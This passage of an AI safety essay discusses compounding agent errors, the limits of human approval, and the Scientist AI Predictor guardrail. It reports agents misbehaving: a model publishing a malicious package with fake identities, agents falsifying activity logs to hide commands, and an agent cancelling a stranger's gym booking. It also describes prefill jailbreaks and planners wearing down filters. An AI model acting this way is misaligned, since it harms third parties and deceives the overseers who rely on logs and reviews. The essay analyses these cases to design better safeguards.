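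The table shows how much recovery matters when ε is 1 percent. In the third column, the model recovers after each mistake, while in the last column it never recovers from its first mistake.

| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Average wrong steps with recovery | Average wrong steps without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | **37** |

When a task is ten times as long, a model makes ten times as many wrong steps if it recovers from its errors, and about 70 times as many if it doesn't. An agent that edits files under version control is close to the third column, where the model recovers, because it can undo a bad edit. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, it may be in the last column, where the model doesn't recover, from then on.

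In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that imitation can do better than the older bound suggests. They study learners trained with log loss, the usual loss for language models. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner uses one set of weights for every step, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows at most linearly with the length of the task. When the total reward for a task has a fixed maximum, the bound doesn't depend on length.

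Their proof uses the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of adding up errors from separate steps. When the learner uses the same weights at every step, each step of a long demonstration helps it learn all the others. The 37 percent in the table is still correct for an error rate of 1 percent per step, but a learner trained on longer demonstrations may have a lower error rate. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert didn't get worse as the task got longer. Results for generating language were similar but less clear.

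Agents that learned from human text don't fit the assumptions very well. People respond to the same situation in different ways, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert's choices are random. Linear growth is still possible if single mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues also assume that the expert's action depends only on a state the learner can see, which excludes the repair example because its diagnosis is hidden.

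Language models tend to continue in the direction they have started. Marks and colleagues mention that if someone makes a model's reply begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model often goes on to help with a request it would have refused. The continuation is a reasonable prediction, since people who agree to help usually do.

Something similar may explain why several models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests continued an attack already under way but almost never carried one out in new scenarios. A cleaner experiment would be to insert the same mistake into half of an agent's runs and compare later error rates between the two halves.

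Errors may also compound less in a language model than in a robot trained only on perfect demonstrations, because people write down many of their mistakes and what they did next. A model trained on long debugging sessions has had thousands of examples of recovery, though probably few involving mistakes that only a language model would make.

### What imitation still guarantees

If a model imitates people closely enough over whole runs, its actions are about as safe as theirs, and this holds whether or not a harness executes them. Let h be the probability that a person's run causes some harm. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between the model's probability of the event and the person's. Then

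P(the model's run causes the harm) ≤ h + δ.

Both probabilities must refer to the same task in the same environment, and the model has to continue from its own earlier actions. A low prediction error on recorded text doesn't show that δ is small. In the repair example, the model could predict the experts' transcripts perfectly and still have a large δ, because it acts without their diagnosis.

The guarantee is also weak for rare disasters. Suppose an engineer destroys a database once in 100,000 runs, and an imitator has a δ of 1 percent. The upper bound on the imitator's rate is then 1.001 percent, about a thousand times the engineer's rate. The imitator's true rate may be far lower, since most of its departures from the engineer's behavior could be harmless, but a small δ doesn't guarantee that they are.

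Even a perfect imitator would reproduce people's worst behaviour at the rate it occurs in people. If one administrator in 10,000 would sabotage a system in a certain situation, a faithful model would do so in about 100 of a million runs of that situation. A lower sampling temperature would make these outputs rarer, but the model would then imitate people less faithfully.

Outcome training weakens the guarantee further by moving the model away from what people do. In the earlier example of two commands, it raised the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.83 even with a KL penalty, so δ is 0.63 for that choice alone. Evidence that the trained model is safe has to come from its own behaviour, because the record of the people it learned from is now weak evidence of how it will act.

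## The argument for keeping prediction and action apart

Developers could avoid depending on what a model has learned to want or imitate by letting it only answer questions and leaving every action to a person. The older form of this argument has four steps:

1. The system only produces answers.
2. An answer has no effect until a person acts on it.
3. The person can recognise an answer that would lead to harm.
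4. So the system causes no harm that a person hasn't had a chance to stop.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for such systems, reproduced in the discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but is not trying to maximise any quantity. He called this kind of system a tool, as opposed to an agent. A tool might calculate which action scores best, just as an agent might, but it displays the result instead of carrying out the action.

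In *Thinking Inside the Box*, published the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an oracle might have goals of its own, so they looked at ways to confine it and control its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on the answers they get, so an oracle with a goal could pursue it through their actions.

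The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people wouldn't leave such systems as tools. A system that acts directly is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person, so its owner has an advantage over more cautious competitors. He also argued that agents become more capable, because they can learn which data to look at, what to compute and which experiments to run. The spread of harnesses has confirmed at least the commercial part of his argument.

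### What a person's approval restores

Automatic execution removes step 2. When a harness runs `mv` as soon as the model has written it, nobody decides whether the file should move. If the harness requires approval for some calls, a person decides on those calls again, but the argument then depends on step 3, and recognising a harmful call takes time and knowledge.

Human reviewers quickly run out of time to check every action. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in the run where it published its malicious package. Spending 30 seconds on each would take a person more than 15 hours. If five of the actions were harmful and the reviewer had an independent 90 percent chance of catching each, the chance of catching all five would be 59 percent. In practice people approve whole plans or categories of command, so nobody judges the individual calls.

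A single call can also be hard to judge. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case reported by ABC News. An Australian man was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. If the harness had asked him whether to cancel another customer's reservation, he would probably have refused. But he might well have approved the same action if he had seen only a line of code containing a reservation number.

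The value of approval depends on who describes the action. An agent that writes its own description can mislead the person reading it, and even logs may be unreliable. Lu and Bengio report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 percent of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale.

The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was in effect an approver too, and rejected the model's change even though it had created fake identities to support it. This is encouraging, but the maintainer was reviewing one change to a familiar project, not one of 1,800 calls.

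A person who can't foresee what a command will do could ask another model to predict it. That model's forecasts then matter as much as the agent's intentions, so the person needs a reason to trust the forecasts.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a model trained specifically to make such forecasts. They argue that an AI poses the danger they fear only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Their design is meant to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities. Bengio and colleagues formalized the proposal mathematically in 2026. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a context x and a statement y and returns the probability that y is true. It keeps no memory between questions.

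The Predictor learns from data that records everything as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. For instance, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is recorded as something the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025. An ordinary language model learns to continue such a text in its author's voice, whereas the Predictor has to explain why the author wrote it and must always consider the possibility that the author wrote it because it is true.

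Suppose a software vendor announces that a patch, an update that fixes a security flaw, won't interrupt service. Of similar patches, 80 percent are harmless. The vendor calls 99 percent of the harmless ones safe, but also 90 percent of the harmful ones. The probability that this patch is harmless is then

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81,

so the announcement is worth very little. If the system had stored it as a fact, the probability would be 1. A test on a copy of the customer's system is better evidence. If 95 percent of harmless patches pass the test and 30 percent of harmful ones do, a pass raises the probability to 0.93.

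These are Bayesian posterior probabilities, which combine an initial estimate with the evidence. The training target is the posterior for every question the Predictor might receive,

Pₙ(y given x) = P₀(y given x and Dₙ),

where P₀ holds the initial probabilities, which favour simple causal theories, and Dₙ is the dataset. The loss is zero only if all the Predictor's answers match this target. Computing the target exactly is infeasible, so the Predictor approximates it. A second network, the Explainer, helps by suggesting unobserved facts that might bear on a question, and the Predictor averages over whether they are true.

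### Consequence-invariant training

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of deployed answers can't enter the loss, the updates or the choice among saved versions. Training can still penalise the Predictor for forecasting those effects badly. The restriction rules out outcome training and selecting predictors by their record in use. A developer who later observes an answer's effects may add them to a future model's training data as ordinary records, so forecasts can still influence later models.

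Bengio and colleagues also define this property formally, using symmetries between possible futures. For example, suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A predictor could steer the counter toward +5 by leaning toward "up" when the counter is below 5 and toward "down" when it is above. An invariant predictor can't do this, because it has to treat mirror-image situations symmetrically. If it leans toward "up" at −3, it has to lean equally toward "down" at +3, where steering toward +5 would require leaning toward "up".

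The definition doesn't rule out steering toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also apply the invariance requirement only to the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors no matter how neutral its training is.

### One patch, from proposal to decision

The Predictor only makes estimates. Outer code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, receives a goal, plans, proposes actions and queries the Predictor before carrying them out. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to deploy a patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the outer code compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

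The 2026 paper gives a precise rule for blocking an answer, and the same rule can be applied to an action. If H is a harm that the designers have specified, the outer code calculates

rise in risk = logit P(H if the action goes ahead) − logit P(H if it doesn't),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and treats negative values as zero. It blocks the action if the rise reaches a threshold α. Suppose H is an outage of a hospital's booking system and α is 0.5. The vendor's announcement and the test leave about a 7 percent chance that the patch causes an outage.

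| Proposal | Chance of outage if it goes ahead | Chance if it doesn't | Rise in risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install on all servers tonight | 7% | 0.5% | 2.71 | **Block** |
| Install on one spare server and watch it for a day | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.18 | Allow |
| Install on all servers while attackers are using the flaw | 7% | 10% | 0 | Allow |

After blocking the first proposal, the outer code might request a safer one, such as the second, from the planner or refer the decision to a person. After the harness installs the patch on the spare server, the server's logs provide new evidence for the next question.

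The third row shows how much depends on what happens when an answer is withheld. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding it is the cautious choice, and they acknowledge that an agent needs a separately chosen safe default when doing nothing is itself risky. The rule also covers only the harm specified as H, so if H is an outage, a patch that exposes patient records without causing an outage would pass.

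This arrangement could make human approval practical again. If the outer code settled 99 percent of 1,800 calls, a person could review the remaining 18 in three hours, at ten minutes each. But she would never see the harmful calls that the Predictor had wrongly rated as safe.

### What the safety bound covers

The central theorem of the 2026 paper is that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, the bound mentioned earlier. A predictor counts as dangerous if the answers left after the outer code blocks those it flags as risky would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The bound holds at every stage of training, so it also applies if the developer stops early.

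To illustrate why R, the share of dangerous predictors before training, should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot, where severely harming 100 users might take 100 misjudged messages to each. If 1 percent of predictors would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all of them is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

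They offer this only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

Harm can be much easier to cause than in this example when outputs are executed. If a harness lets an agent delete the only copy of a database, one wrongly approved command is enough, and the same rough calculation gives 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases because they consider only harms that require many errors or very large ones. They also exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The bound is therefore least useful where a single tool call can do irreversible damage. Backups, narrow permissions and staged installation would help because more things would have to go wrong before harm occurred.

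Small risks can also accumulate. If 100 actions each raised the log-odds of an outage by 0.05, and the increases added up, the probability of an outage would rise from 0.5 percent to about 43 percent without any action coming near the threshold of 0.5. The wider safety argument therefore also assumes that the whole series of approved actions would be safe enough if the Predictor matched the posterior perfectly. The rule for single actions doesn't guarantee this. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a real system might need a total budget for risk.

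### Objections and replies

Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem for a system that is supposed to have no influence of its own. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the model what would happen if its answer had no effect, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. But they noted that if the imagined situation contradicts the data, it has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined and training can't rule out any answer.

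In the 2026 version, the Predictor forecasts the effect of announcing each possible value, and the outer code searches for a value that stays correct once people have heard it. In the earlier example of a bank run, both 0.20 and 0.98 qualify, and the code could select 0.20 by following a written rule to choose the less harmful forecast. Somebody still decides which future to bring about, but the decision is written in code that others can inspect.

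Another objection is that, although a perfectly trained Predictor matches the posterior, training passes through many imperfect predictors, and one of them might contain a hidden planner that deliberately underrates certain harms. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would have to either appear in the system's explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the bound makes unlikely. They concede that a network might contain knowledge that it can't express in words, which this check would miss.

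Bengio and colleagues also describe how to test the bound. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Direct sampling is unlikely to work, because developers would deploy predictors with a low loss, and a random network almost never has one. They suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are.

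Better training doesn't help with harms that the data can't reveal. Suppose the patch disables an old controller that no document mentions. An honest Predictor would rate the risk as low, the outer code would allow the installation, and the service would fail. More computing power would only bring the Predictor closer to a posterior that is wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to reflect uncertainty about hazards that the data leave open, and they recommend cautious thresholds. But they accept that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information. They also assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past, which is reasonable for physics but less obviously so for a new kind of cyberattack.

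The objection that matters most for execution is that anyone can build an agent around a predictor. Bengio and colleagues described the method themselves in 2025. A user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, has software carry out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. An ordinary harness runs this same loop, and it works without changing the Predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system check for harm, and rely on security measures and law to prevent deliberate misuse.

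The 2026 paper states that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system" and leaves the safety of such systems to later work. It allows the outer code to search databases or run simulations to improve an answer, as long as the results enter as marked records and the Predictor is not trained on what its calls achieve. Such training would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove.

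### Untested so far

None of these three papers reports a working system. The 2026 paper sets out what the data-marking process must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Its claims about accuracy assume that a network trained this way would understand ordinary language about as well as current models do, which nobody has shown. The full design also requires training from scratch, because a pretrained language model may already have absorbed human drives.

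Partial tests would require far fewer resources. The 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing language model as an interim check on agents, and the 2026 paper suggests that fine-tuning one on marked data could provide early evidence. Researchers could ask such a model whether a vendor's patch is safe, and separately whether the vendor would call it safe. If the two answers always changed together, the marking would have failed. Researchers could then compare how often this model and an ordinary one, given the same evidence, approve harmful commands on a real computer.

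### What moves to the outer code

The older argument fails when outputs are carried out automatically, because its main premise was that a person decides what to do. The argument about the Predictor's training still applies if its assumptions hold. Installing a patch because of a forecast doesn't change the weights or reward the forecast for its effects, as long as the developer keeps the outcome out of training.

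This doesn't make the installation safe. Much of the original problem is now in the outer code, which proposes the action, defines the harm, sets the threshold and chooses what to do when an action is rejected. Moving it there is an improvement when that code is short and readable, because a threshold of 0.5 is easier to inspect than a preference spread across billions of weights. But a useful agent also needs something that can invent good plans, and Bengio and colleagues allow the outer code to get them from an untrusted agentic model. If that model is an ordinary language model trained on outcomes, the system still contains goals that nobody can read, and the Predictor filters the plans they produce.

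A planner can wear down a filter without meaning to. Suppose the Predictor wrongly passes 1 percent of harmful proposals, and each time the outer code blocks one, the planner submits a variant. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful variants gets through would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

Real errors would be correlated, which could make this better or worse. A planner that learned which wordings pass would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2025, when they required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks and proposed rejecting requests that rest on contradictory or very improbable premises. Outer code could also limit the number of revisions and send repeated refusals to a person.

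Gwern's point about competition also applies to these limits. An agent that waits for checks will be slower than one that doesn't, and its company can speed it up by changing the threshold in one line of code, without retraining.
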